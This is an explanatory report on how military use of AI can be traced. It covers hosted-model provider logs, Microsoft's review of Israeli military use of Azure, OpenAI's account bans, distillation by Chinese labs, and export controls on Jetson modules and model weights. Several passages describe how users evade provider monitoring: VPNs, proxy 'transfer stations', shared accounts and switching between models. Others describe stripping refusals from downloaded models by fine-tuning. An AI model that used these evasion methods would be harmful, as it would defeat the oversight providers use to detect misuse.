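An army can run a downloaded open-weight model without the developer finding out, but its requests to a hosted model go to servers that the provider controls. The provider may therefore hold better records of military use than any outside investigator could assemble. How useful those records are depends on who sold the service, where it runs and what the provider has promised not to read.

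### What a provider can see

A provider has the name, email address and payment details the customer gave when opening the account. Each request arrives from an internet address, which indicates a rough location, and the provider can log the time, the model, the prompt and the answer. Because business customers usually pay by the token, the provider also knows how much text each one sends and receives, even if it deletes the text.

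A customer's usage volume alone can reveal misuse. In a joint advisory on distillation by Chinese companies, the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) advised AI companies to look for accounts whose usage is out of proportion to their subscription, and for new accounts that reach maximum usage immediately.

A provider that hosts its model can train it to refuse certain requests, suspend an account, or pass information to the authorities. If users download the model instead, only the trained refusals remain, and users can remove them by fine-tuning. A downloaded model runs on the user's own computer, offline if necessary, so the developer receives no requests to log and has no account to close.

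### Microsoft, OpenAI and the Israeli military

The best-documented military use of hosted models is Israel's use of Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service, which sells access to OpenAI's models. +972 Magazine published *Leaked documents expose deep ties between Israeli army and Microsoft* in January 2025 after a joint investigation with the Guardian and the Hebrew news site Local Call. The article drew on commercial records from Israel's Defence Ministry and files from Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary. The army began buying access to GPT-4 in August 2023, two months before Hamas attacked Israel. In the first year of the war, translation made up about half of the army's monthly consumption of Azure's AI services, and GPT-4 about a quarter.

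By March 2024 that consumption was 64 times as high as in the month before the war. *Israel's use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions* (Mednick, Burke and Biesecker, 2025), an Associated Press investigation published a month after the first article, put the increase by March 2024 at nearly 200 times. The two figures have different starting points and may cover different services. Both start from a low level of use, and neither article gives the underlying amounts, so the figures are evidence of fast adoption but not of how much work the models did.

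The Irish Examiner's *US-made AI empowers Israel's warfare*, a longer version of the AP investigation, draws on interviews with six current and former members of the Israeli army and more than a dozen current and former employees of technology companies. It also draws on a document about a three-year, $133 million contract between Microsoft and the ministry. The military's agreements included at least 635 subscriptions, listed under particular divisions, units, bases or project code words. Microsoft could therefore often identify the unit behind an account from its records, though a code word might not reveal what the unit was doing.

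An Israeli intelligence officer told the AP that the army uses Azure to transcribe and translate phone calls, texts and audio messages gathered through mass surveillance. Analysts can search this material for conversations in which people give each other directions, for example, and compare it with the army's own targeting systems to pinpoint locations. These systems include Gospel, which suggests targets, and Lavender, which rates people from 0 to 100 by how likely they are to be militants.

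The company data did not specify which OpenAI models the army used. OpenAI published the weights of its speech-recognition model, Whisper, in 2022, so the army could run it on its own computers without leaving a record in any company's logs.

OpenAI told the AP that it had no partnership with Israel's military. This is consistent with the leaked records, because the army bought access from Microsoft. A reseller holds the customer's account, so the model's developer may know little about the buyer.

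### From a translated call to an airstrike

None of these records shows a Microsoft or OpenAI model inside a weapon. In the process the officers described, software translates a call, an analyst or another program compares it with other intelligence, a targeting system suggests a place or person, and officers decide whether to strike. A translation error can still affect that decision. One intelligence officer had seen targeting errors based on incorrect machine translations from Arabic to Hebrew, but the AP did not identify the software responsible.

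The army says that an Arabic-speaking officer must review any translated call used to identify a target, and that analysts examine each target with senior officers. The value of these checks depends on how much time people have for them. Tal Mimran, a former reserve legal officer, told the AP that up to 20 people once needed a day or more to approve a single airstrike, and that the military now approves hundreds a week.

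An Israeli strike in southern Lebanon in November 2023 killed three girls and their grandmother in a car. An Israeli intelligence officer told the AP that AI had probably pinpointed a residence, that people had then decided to strike, and that the error could have happened at any point. The army denied using AI during the strike and refused to say whether AI had helped select the target. No published evidence connects a Microsoft service to this attack.

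An investigator would need the army's or the provider's records to trace the use of a hosted model, since a teardown of the weapon would not reveal it. The Molniya's drive contained code for recognising targets because the software was on the drone, but fragments of an Israeli missile would contain nothing about a translation made on a server days earlier.

### What Microsoft found

Microsoft stated in May 2025 that it had interviewed dozens of employees, assessed documents and found "no evidence to date" that its Azure and AI technologies had been used to target or harm people in Gaza (Microsoft, 2025). The statement was apparently the company's first public acknowledgement of its wartime sales to the Israeli military (Biesecker, Burke and Mednick, 2025). Microsoft also disclosed that it had given Israel limited emergency help after the Hamas attack, approving some requests and denying others,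 so it judged individual uses in at least that instance.

In the same statement, Microsoft said it cannot see how customers use its software on their own servers, or what the ministry does on its government cloud, which other companies supply. The finding of no evidence therefore covered only part of the military's computing. According to the records +972 Magazine described, about a third of the purchases were for air-gapped systems, which are not connected to the internet or other public networks. It is unknown whether GPT-4 ran on any of them.

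Microsoft changed its position after new reporting in August 2025. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, from another joint investigation with the Guardian and Local Call, revealed that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, kept recordings of millions of Palestinian phone calls on Azure. Leaked documents suggested that 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio, were on servers in the Netherlands. It is unclear how much of this belonged to Unit 8200. Three Israeli intelligence sources said the unit's archive had helped plan lethal airstrikes in Gaza.

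Microsoft replied that it had not known of any surveillance of civilians. Some of its staff may have had a good idea of it, since its engineers had worked with the unit daily and an intelligence source said it was "pretty clear" what the audio files were. The Israeli army denied that Microsoft had worked with it on storing or processing data at all.

On 25 September 2025, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, contradicted that denial. He wrote in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that a new review had found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's reporting, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions. Its reviewers had read financial statements, internal documents and staff messages, but the company's privacy commitments kept them from reading the ministry's files. Smith thanked the Guardian, whose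 sources had information that Microsoft "could not access".

Microsoft could confirm from its own records that the account existed and what it consumed, but it had to learn from outsiders what the data was for. It made the suspension under its ban on the mass surveillance of civilians. Smith did not mention the airstrikes, and the suspension does not show that Microsoft's services helped carry them out.

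By then the unit had probably moved the data out of the Netherlands. According to Guardian extracts on the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's website, it appears to have done so within days of the August article, and intelligence sources said it planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. A customer can carry on elsewhere after a provider ends its own involvement in this way.

Suspension can also make evidence harder to check. The Yeshiva World's *EVIDENCE AT RISK* (2026) reported that Microsoft's restrictions were complicating the American prosecution of a man accused of taking part in the Hamas attack, because six recordings were difficult to authenticate. This account would need other confirmation to carry much weight.

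Microsoft closed the matter in June 2026. The company reported in its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* that the findings had not changed and that the ministry remained a customer. It promised to review national-security contracts more closely before signing them and to give employees new ways to raise concerns. The Decoder, a technology news site, pointed out that nobody had examined the military data itself.

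### Accounts that OpenAI closed

OpenAI regularly publishes reports on accounts it has banned, which show how much a provider can learn when it reads prompts. In the case nearest to military work, OpenAI found that hackers had used its models to improve programs for guessing passwords and scanning servers, and to research the American defence industry and military networks. This looks more like preparation for espionage than work on a weapon. Other bans concerned surveillance and propaganda. OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025), for example, describes users "apparently linked" to Chinese government bodies who wanted help planning surveillance.

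The company usually attributes accounts by combining several clues. In OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026), the clues included prompts in Simplified Chinese, requests to edit work reports, and the use of VPNs, which hide a user's location. Language and VPN use are weak evidence of a user's employer, but work reports are better because they may describe a task, an office or a superior.

In October 2026, OpenAI used similar material to expose a Russian influence operation in Latin America, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). OpenAI does not allow access from Russia, so the operators used VPNs. They used ChatGPT mainly to write internal reports to an unknown superior, which described a front organisation called the Social Research Center. OpenAI believes that the centre's employees did not know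 they were working for a Russian group, so they might have given an honest but wrong answer if asked about their employer. OpenAI passed information on the case to the authorities.

A provider also sees only what happens on its own service. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) reported that Chinese-language accounts had used ChatGPT to refine automated phishing that they wanted to run on DeepSeek. OpenAI matched one group it had banned to a group Anthropic had described, which suggests that providers could learn more by sharing their records. OpenAI again warned in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) that such users may switch models at different stages of their work.

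Threat reports from model providers are a poor guide to how many armies use hosted models, because they cover people who broke the provider's rules, often while hiding who they were. In January 2024 OpenAI removed its explicit ban on "military and warfare" uses, and it now allows some national-security work. An army that uses a model openly under a contract may therefore never appear in a threat report.

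### When abilities pass into an open-weight model

Closing a customer's account does not recover the answers already collected, and a developer can still use them to train a new model by distillation. If the answers include the original model's written reasoning, the new model can learn intermediate steps as well as conclusions. If the developer then publishes the new model, anyone can download it and use abilities that came partly from the hosted model.

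Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported that in April 2026 the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused mostly China-based groups of doing this through proxy accounts. On 8 September, the NSA, CISA and FBI said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from American models since late 2024, in millions of requests, and that the Chinese government probably knew.

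According to the agencies, some requests went through cloud companies or through services that combine many providers and remove user details. Others went through grey-market proxies known as "transfer stations", and teams of developers shared subscriptions. In such cases the provider's records may identify only an intermediary, much as customs records often identify only a Hong Kong trader.

The dates in the advisory's account of DeepSeek are inconsistent. The agencies wrote that between late 2024 and mid-2025 the company distilled a list of American models to train V3 and R1. The list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released that September. DeepSeek published V3 in December 2024 and R1 a month later, so neither GPT-5 nor Claude Sonnet 4.5 can have contributed to the original versions. GPT-4 and GPT-4o, also on the list, were available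 in time. The agencies may also have meant later updates to V3 and R1, but then their end date is wrong.

The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model. Moonshot could have run it on its own servers without an OpenAI account, so its presence on the list is not evidence of improper access.

China's Commerce Ministry rejected the accusations the next day. A spokesperson called them groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, according to Chen and Li (2026) in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, an article in the state newspaper Global Times. The ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies. The American agencies also recognise distillation as a legitimate technique. They object to its scale and to companies breaking terms of use and hiding their identities,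 and defending the technique does not address those objections.

It is harder to determine how much distillation has contributed to China's progress. The agencies called it the "critical core" of the companies' model development, and the House Homeland Security Committee took a similar view. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) noted that neither the advisory nor Anthropic's disclosures, which attributed campaigns to seven Chinese labs, measure its contribution. Reuters reported in November 2026 that one American official saw distillation as the main reason the gap had narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

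The number of tokens cannot settle this, because a relatively small set of good examples late in training can greatly change a model's behaviour. The best test would be to train the same model with and without the distilled data, which only the companies could do.

No public investigation has linked a weapon to a model distilled from a hosted one. Ukrainian specialists have described detectors that find objects in camera images, while the abilities that the agencies say DeepSeek extracted include legal work, writing and answering questions. The closest candidate is Norinco's P60 vehicle, which Chinese officials promoted as powered by DeepSeek. To establish a link, an investigator would have to show that the vehicle runs a DeepSeek model and that its developer trained that version on the outputs of American models. Comparing weights would not show whether it was trained on those outputs. An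 American provider might be able to identify the accounts that collected the answers, but it could not tell from its logs which army later ran the resulting model.

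## What export controls cover

An American distributor can normally ship a Jetson Orin NX to Singapore or Shenzhen without a licence, but needs one to ship it to Russia and would almost certainly not get it. After Ukraine found a Jetson in the Monochrome missile, *Nvidia Jetson chip found in Russian cruise missile, Ukraine claims* (Shilov, 2026) distinguished AI accelerators, which are export controlled, from hardware that runs AI models locally, which is not. This distinction holds for most of the world but not for Russia, because the restrictions on AI accelerators work differently from those on exports to Russia.

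### Items, destinations and users

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, administers export controls on civilian goods, software and technology with possible military uses. Whether an export needs a licence can depend on what the item is, where it is going, or who will use it and for what.

BIS keeps a list of controlled items, and each entry has a code. In 3A090, the entry for advanced AI chips, the 3 stands for electronics and the A for physical goods. A listed item may need a licence for some countries but not others. Its entry gives the reasons for the control, and the exporter checks these against a chart of countries to see whether a licence is needed.

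Companies usually classify their own products, and Nvidia's *Export Regulations* gives the company's codes "for informational purposes only". *Jetson Xavier NX Module*, a listing by the distributor Arrow, puts that older Jetson under 5A992.c, the code for mass-market products that contain encryption. A reply in *Jetson ECCN codes*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, gave the same code for another module of that generation. The Orin NX very probably has it too. Exports under this code need a licence only for a few heavily sanctioned destinations.

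Controls based on destination, end use or end user can cover goods that are not on the control list. For example, a seller who knows that a buyer will put an ordinary pump into a missile may need a licence for the pump. BIS counts awareness of a high probability as knowledge, so a seller cannot avoid the rule by ignoring obvious signs. BIS can also require licences for sales to a company by adding it to the Entity List, or write to a single exporter to impose a requirement immediately.

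A licence application names the buyer, the end user and the purpose, so a control can help investigators trace a product even when BIS approves the sale. Jetsons normally need no licence for Hong Kong, so the sales that matter most to them usually have no application on file.

One control on advanced chips shows why the type of rule matters. BIS introduced it in November 2023 as an end-user control, which required exporters to get a licence to sell to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent was in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China or Russia, even if the buyer was elsewhere. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 moved the requirement for the most powerful chips into a worldwide system based on destination. In May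 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce that rule, and exporters no longer knew whether the older requirement still applied.

Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026) recount in *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* that the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found on 12 May 2026 that the press release announcing non-enforcement was a rule. BIS should therefore have submitted it to Congress. On 31 May, after a year of confusion, BIS confirmed that the headquarters requirement had applied all along.

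The current rule, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026. It formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule and kept the headquarters requirement. It also added a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees too high a risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the sales. Another addition is an end-use control on data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to companies from embargoed countries. None of this affects a Jetson, because the new requirements cover only advanced chips and related computers, software and technology.

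### Scoring a Jetson

BIS uses a score called total processing performance (TPP) to decide which chips are advanced. An exporter calculates TPP by multiplying the trillions of operations a chip can do per second by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Chips usually do about half as many operations per second on 16-bit numbers as on 8-bit ones, so the score is roughly the same for both.

NVIDIA's preliminary data sheet for the Orin NX gives two speeds for the 16-gigabyte version, 100 trillion "sparse" and 50 trillion "dense" 8-bit operations a second. The sparse figure includes multiplications by zero that the chip can skip. BIS uses the dense figure, so the score is

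50 × 8 = 400.

The limits in entry 3A090 are much higher. PolicyRisk's *Chip Export Rules Get Nerdy Licensing Tweak* lists scores of 4,800, 2,400 and 1,600. Any data-centre chip that reaches 4,800 falls under the entry. Chips between 1,600 and 4,800 do so only if their performance density, the score divided by the chip's area, is also high enough. No chip below 1,600 qualifies on processing performance.

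| Chip or limit | TPP |
|---|---|
| Jetson TX2, found in the Lancet and Klyn drones | about 21 |
| Jetson Orin NX, 16 GB | 400 |
| Jetson AGX Orin, 64 GB | 1,104 |
| Lowest score that can bring a chip under 3A090 | 1,600 |
| Score above which density no longer matters | 4,800 |
| Upper limit for case-by-case licensing to China | 21,000 |

The Orin NX has one-twelfth of the score at which export controls apply to a chip regardless of its density. Even the AGX Orin, a larger and more expensive module that NVIDIA rates at 138 trillion dense operations per second, is below the lowest limit.

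NVIDIA now advertises 157 trillion operations a second for the Orin NX, because later software lets it run faster. Multiplying 157 by eight gives a score of 1,256, still below 1,600. The advertised speed is also a sparse figure, and if the dense speed is half of it, as on the data sheet, the score is about 630.

BIS set these limits with data centres in mind. Under a January 2026 BIS rule, exporters can apply for case-by-case licences to sell chips that score below 21,000 to China, subject to a limit on memory speed and other conditions. This covers Nvidia's H200, which scores about 15,800, roughly 40 times the Orin NX's score. A Chinese company may therefore get permission to buy an H200, while a Russian company has almost no lawful way to buy an Orin NX.

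The new control on data centres would also do little to stop anyone training a drone's object detector. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the limit at a combined score of 12,000,000, equal to about 760 H200s. The small version of YOLOv5 takes about two days to train on a single V100, a data-centre chip from 2017, according to its developers. A Russian developer could rent many times that much computing power without approaching the limit. Training a large language model from scratch, however, may take thousands of chips.

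### The common high-priority list

Russia cannot lawfully import the Orin NX from the United States because BIS also controls exports to Russia by tariff code. BIS keeps the list of common high-priority goods with the EU, the UK and Japan. The list had 45 codes in September 2023, and everything on it needs an American licence for export to Russia or Belarus, according to Thompson Hine's *U.S., UK and EU Announce Updated List of Controlled High-Priority Items* (2023). By February 2024, BIS's *Common High Priority Items List (CHPL)* (2024) had 50 codes.

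Officials sorted the codes into tiers. Tier 1 covers four kinds of integrated circuit that Russia needs for precision weapons and cannot make in sufficient numbers. Tier 2 covers other electronics, including modems. Tier 3 covers further components, such as cameras, antennas and ball bearings, and Tier 4 covers machines for making and testing parts.

A bare processor chip falls under code 8542.31, in Tier 1. Arrow lists the older Jetson module under 8471.50, for processing units, which is in the first part of Tier 3. If the Orin NX has the same code, the chip ranks higher on the list than the finished module that contains it. Both the chip and the module need a licence for export to Russia, but the most comprehensive American controls, including those on products made abroad with American technology, apply to Tiers 1 and 2. The tier matters because factories in Asia make Nvidia's chips.

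Most electronics in a drone like the V2U have a code on the list, including the memory, modem and camera. Electric motors do not, although national sanctions may still forbid selling them to Russia.

Tariff codes are useful because every customs officer and freight company works with them, whereas an American control code is not used on a Turkish import form. Banks and exporters can also use tariff codes to spot unusual orders. The UK government advises businesses to check that goods on the list will not reach Russia through countries that have not imposed sanctions on it.

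The broad codes do no harm when nearly all sales to a country are banned. But if BIS required a licence for every shipment of processors to Hong Kong, it would hold up much of the world's electronics trade.

### European and Chinese rules

The EU's main export-control law, Regulation 2021/821, also starts from a list. Its first annex lists the dual-use items, meaning civilian products with military uses, that exporters need a licence to send out of the EU. The Orin NX is probably too weak to fall under the entries on advanced computing, but Article 4 can still require a licence for it.

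Under that article, an unlisted item needs a licence if the authorities have told the exporter that it is or may be intended for a military end use in a country under an arms embargo. Military end use includes building the item into a weapon, or using it in equipment that makes or tests weapons. An exporter who already knows of such a use must notify the authorities, who then decide whether to require a licence. The clause would apply to a German shop that knew a Russian customer wanted an Orin NX for a drone, but it would be much less useful against a sale to an unknown trader in Hong Kong.

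For Russia, the EU relies mainly on its sanctions rules, Regulation 833/2014, which ban the sale of long lists of goods. Since March 2024, exporters of common high-priority goods have also had to include a clause in contracts with buyers in most other countries forbidding re-export to Russia. This applies even if no official has warned the exporter. The clause lets the exporter sue or stop supplying a buyer who breaks it, but does not help the exporter detect a breach.

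China controls exports under its own Export Control Law of 2020 and dual-use regulations that took effect in December 2024. In September 2023 it began requiring licences for certain drone engines, thermal cameras, lasers and radio equipment. A year later it ended temporary controls on some consumer drones but banned the export of any unlisted civilian drone that the exporter knows is for military use. These drone lists do not cover general-purpose computers such as the Leetop carrier board in the V2U.

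Chinese rules would therefore forbid a company from knowingly sending complete drones to the Russian army, but a company selling a circuit board to a Russian trader would face much less legal risk. In December 2024 China banned exports of dual-use items to American military users, but it has announced no comparable ban for Russia's armed forces. Since China is the main route for the parts found in Russian weapons, this gap probably matters more than any remaining gap in American or European law.

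### Closed and open weights

For most of their history, export controls on AI were controls on chips. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (the AI Diffusion Rule) added a control on the weights of some advanced closed models under a new entry, 4E091, where 4 stands for computers and E for technology.

According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, the control on model weights covered models trained with at least 10^26 operations. It did not cover open-weight models of any size. It also exempted closed models weaker than the best open ones, because requiring a licence for them is pointless if the buyer can download something better. Companies headquartered in the United States or certain allied countries could send most other controlled weights abroad without a licence, except to embargoed countries.

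None of the models in the documented military projects would have reached the limit, even if their developers had kept them closed. Researchers commonly estimate training operations for a language model as six times the number of weights in use multiplied by the number of tokens in the training data. LLaMA-13B, the base of ChatBIT, has 13 billion weights, and Meta trained it on about a trillion tokens:

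6 × (13 × 10^9) × 10^12 ≈ 8 × 10^22.

That is less than a thousandth of the limit. DeepSeek's V3 uses about 37 billion of its weights for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3 × 10^24 operations, a thirtieth of the limit. The V100 can do at most 125 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so two days of training YOLOv5 on it would take at most about 2 × 10^19 operations, roughly one five-millionth of the limit.

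BIS never enforced the control. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* records that the agency announced the withdrawal on 13 May 2025, two days before the rule was to take effect. The rule stayed in the regulations until November 2026, when BIS removed most of it, including the entry for weights, according to Morrison Foerster. Nothing equivalent has replaced it.

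### Published information

BIS's export controls probably would not have covered open weights even without the exclusion in the AI Diffusion Rule. American export rules do not apply to most published software and technology, meaning it is available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. This is why a textbook on rocket engines can be exported freely, as can most open-source software. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares the exemption to a similar one in sanctions law and traces both to the constitutional protection of free expression.

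Weights that anyone can download fit the exemption well. Some developers make users accept terms first, though, and a court might have to decide whether those terms count as restrictions on further distribution. A model that a contractor fine-tunes in private is not published, so an American who sent one to the Russian military would face the end-use controls even if the original model was published. A Russian developer who downloads YOLOv5 and fine-tunes it in Russia is not exporting anything.

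Congress could change the law. After Reuters reported on ChatBIT in November 2024, Michael McCaul, then chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, called for the ENFORCE Act, a bill that could have stopped American developers from releasing open weights. Just Security's *The United States Must Win The Global Open Source AI Race* replied that the Llama model used for ChatBIT dated from early 2023, that China already had models as good as American ones, and that a ban would let Chinese models take over the market.

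The reply has become stronger since then because the leading open-weight models are now Chinese, and foreign armies could still download them under an American ban. A control would also have to come before release, since nobody can recall the copies. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) reports that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b alone had more than three million downloads a month from one website. A control would come years too late for the detectors in drones. The best remaining argument for one concerns future American models with abilities that no open model has.

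### Whether using a hosted model is an export

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department tried to control AI models that their developer, Anthropic, had not released for download. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a letter ordered the company to get a licence before exporting its Mythos and Fable models or giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to them. Anthropic could not reliably sort users by nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone within hours. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, called the order the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

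The government was worried about cyberattacks, but the letter cited a rule on military-intelligence uses in a few countries, including Russia and China. The Harvard Law Review essay noted that the letter did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. Commerce soon lifted the restrictions in stages. *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (Axios, 2026) reported on 27 June that approved organisations could use Mythos again, and *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reported the end of the restrictions on both models three days later.

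The letter left open whether a person abroad who sends a prompt and receives an answer has received an export. BIS had long treated similar services as outside its rules. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this position to a 2009 advisory opinion that providing computing power over the internet was not subject to those rules, and to a 2014 opinion confirming it. BIS took a similar view of software that foreigners could use remotely but not download.

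Rozenshtein considers model weights the clearest fit for export control because they are the technology itself. Users of a hosted model never receive the weights, but Commerce could argue that they can still extract the model's abilities from its answers through distillation. The Harvard Law Review essay finds this argument weak, because BIS does not treat giving a compiled program to a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though a skilled engineer can work back from the program toward its source code.

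In November 2026, BIS narrowed its old position, but only for large-scale access to advanced chips. If an army uses an American hosted model through a reseller, the ban on certain military end uses is still the control most likely to apply, though its application to prompts and answers is unsettled. Anthropic's case shows that the government can make a provider switch off a hosted model in an afternoon, which no government could do to Llama.

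### Chips that report their location

Some members of Congress want advanced chips to have features that help enforce export controls. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in May 2025, would have required a way to verify the location of chips under 3A090 and of computers containing them. It would also have required exporters to tell BIS if they learned that a chip had been diverted.

The usual proposal for checking a chip's location relies on the speed of light. A server at a known place sends the chip a message that only that chip can answer correctly, using a secret key built into it, and times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a chip replies to a server in Singapore within 2 milliseconds, the signal has covered at most 400 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 200 kilometres of the server. A chip in Moscow, about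 8,400 kilometres away, would need at least 84 milliseconds to reply. A slow reply proves much less, because network congestion also causes delays.

This suits a chip in a data centre, which stays in one building, has a permanent connection and costs tens of thousands of dollars. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built optional software of this kind for its data-centre chips. China had summoned the company that summer over fears that its chips contained tracking features or remote off-switches, which Nvidia denied.

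The 2025 bill would not have applied to Jetsons, since they fall below the limits in 3A090. Extending it to them would achieve little. Many robots work in mines, on farms or at sea without a connection, so Nvidia could not make a module stop working whenever it failed to report. A module in a drone that flies without a radio link could not report either. The check might detect some modules while engineers were developing software on them with an internet connection, but a reply from Russia would not identify who sold the module. Recording serial numbers at each sale would cost less and provide more information for tracing.

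### Tighter controls on small modules

Supporters of tighter controls can cite the Jetsons found in Russian wrecks, including the nearly new one in the Monochrome missile. Under present rules, the first sale to a trader in Hong Kong or Shenzhen is usually legal. The offence comes later, when the trader sends the module on to Russia from a place where American officials have little power. A licence requirement for Hong Kong and mainland China would make the distributor identify the end user before shipping to the trader, and BIS would have a record if the module later turned up in a wreck.

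The control would be hard to write without covering ordinary computers. A limit of 400, the natural choice, would include AMD's Ryzen AI 300 laptop processors, on sale since 2024, whose AI unit also does 50 trillion 8-bit operations a second and so has the same score. Mid-range graphics cards for games score about 1,000. BIS could instead control small, low-power modules sold for use in other machines. That would exempt laptops and game cards but cover the modules that makers of warehouse robots, crop sprayers and inspection cameras buy. Chinese manufacturers, which make many of these products, would have to wait for licences or choose another supplier.

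Other suppliers also make such chips. Rockchip's RK3588, a Chinese processor common on hobby boards, has an AI unit rated at 6 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a score of 48. That is more than twice the score of the TX2, which was still good enough for the Klyn drone in 2026. A developer can move a detector from one kind of chip to another with some work. A control that pushed robot makers toward Chinese chips would increase production of those chips and make them cheaper for everyone, including Russian weapon makers.

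Still, Russian designers keep choosing Jetsons even though Chinese alternatives have been on sale for years. They evidently value the Jetson's speed or software, and losing both would delay them. The length of that delay is unknown, and it may be short for simple tasks such as following a vehicle that an operator has already picked.

BIS could write a narrower rule that exempts small orders and requires a licence, or only a report naming the end user, for shipments of several hundred modules to places from which goods often reach Russia. Most robot makers who buy in bulk could easily show what they build. A Russian workshop could still collect a few dozen modules for tests, but fitting them to thousands of Molniya drones would take either large orders or many small ones, and both would be easier to notice.

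## From wreckage to sanctions and court cases

Sending a Jetson module to Russia without a licence is a crime under American law. Finding one in a wreck suggests that somebody broke the rules, but it doesn't show who, so it isn't enough for a criminal case. American prosecutors have convicted several people of supplying Russia's arms industry since 2022, relying mostly on bank records, messages and searches. They used wreckage to explain why the goods mattered.

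### From a part to a person

If a technician can read the serial number on a recovered module, the maker's and distributor's records should identify its first buyer. Shipping papers may show where the buyer sent the module and how they described it to customs. To convict the buyer of an export crime, prosecutors must also prove that they acted wilfully, meaning that they knew they were breaking the law. Messages between the people involved are usually the best evidence of this.

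Ukraine now records the serial numbers of the components it recovers from Russia's jet-powered Shahed drones, as its sanctions commissioner, Vladyslav Vlasiuk, explained in The New Voice of Ukraine's *Novel Russian jet-powered drones rely on Chinese, Taiwanese, U.S. components* (2026). But many small parts have only a lot code, and a single lot may have been sold to hundreds of buyers.

Tracing a part often stops before the exporter is named. Two years after German customs officers contacted Rheinmetall about the Pierburg fuel pumps, the company told Oshuev and Berdnyk that it was still cooperating with the investigators and could not name the exporter.

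Viktor Winkler, a German sanctions lawyer quoted in the same article, believes that indirect deliveries through countries such as Turkey have declined since 2022 and that criminals increasingly buy from German manufacturers through dummy companies in Germany. Ukrainian intelligence also assumes that Russia obtains most of its German transistors this way. If so, German prosecutors have suspects in their own country. Winkler calls the cases isolated. He could be right even though a year's production of Geran-2 drones would need nearly half a million German transistors, because that many would fit in a van and a few shipments could be enough.

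### How much proof each step needs

Governments and courts act on very different amounts of evidence.

| Step | Who decides | Proof required |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence publication | The agency itself | No legal standard |
| Sanctions listing (United States) | Treasury officials | Reason to believe that the target meets the legal criteria |
| Criminal charge (United States) | A judge or grand jury | Probable cause |
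| Civil suit (United States) | A judge or jury | More likely than not |
| Conviction (United States) | A jury, unless the defendant pleads guilty | Beyond a reasonable doubt |

Charges often give an incomplete account. In an affidavit about radios allegedly smuggled to Russia, an agent of Homeland Security Investigations (2024) wrote that the document was meant "merely" to show probable cause and left out some of what the agent knew.

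A sanctions listing needs less proof than a conviction and takes effect immediately. The US Treasury freezes the company's assets in the United States and forbids Americans to deal with it. Officials can rely on classified material, and the company usually learns of the decision only when they publish it. It can challenge the listing, but American judges rarely overrule the Treasury. European Union courts require a sufficiently solid factual basis and have annulled listings that lacked one.

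Even so, an intelligence publication may lead to nothing. In September 2025 Ukraine's portal listed a jet engine made by the Chinese company Telefly, found in a Russian drone. By 30 November 2026 neither the United States, the EU nor Britain had sanctioned Telefly (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine listed a Chinese Telefly jet engine in a Russian drone*). Neither had Ukraine, although its own specialists had found the engine. Before naming the maker of a part, a government should have some reason to think that the maker, and not a reseller, supplied Russia. A teardown cannot provide that reason.

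### The Brooklyn electronics case

In November 2022, American officials held a shipment of electronics at John F. Kennedy airport in New York. Two men discussed it in messages that prosecutors later obtained. Nikolay Goltsev, a Canadian living in Montreal, wrote that shipping to Russia had become "dangerous" and that he did not understand how the officials had "figured [it] out". Salimdzhon Nasriddinov, who lived in Brooklyn, guessed that Ukrainian complaints about American parts in Russian weapons had started an investigation. The government has not said what first drew its attention. The prosecutors' file number begins with 2022, so they had probably opened a file by the end of that year.

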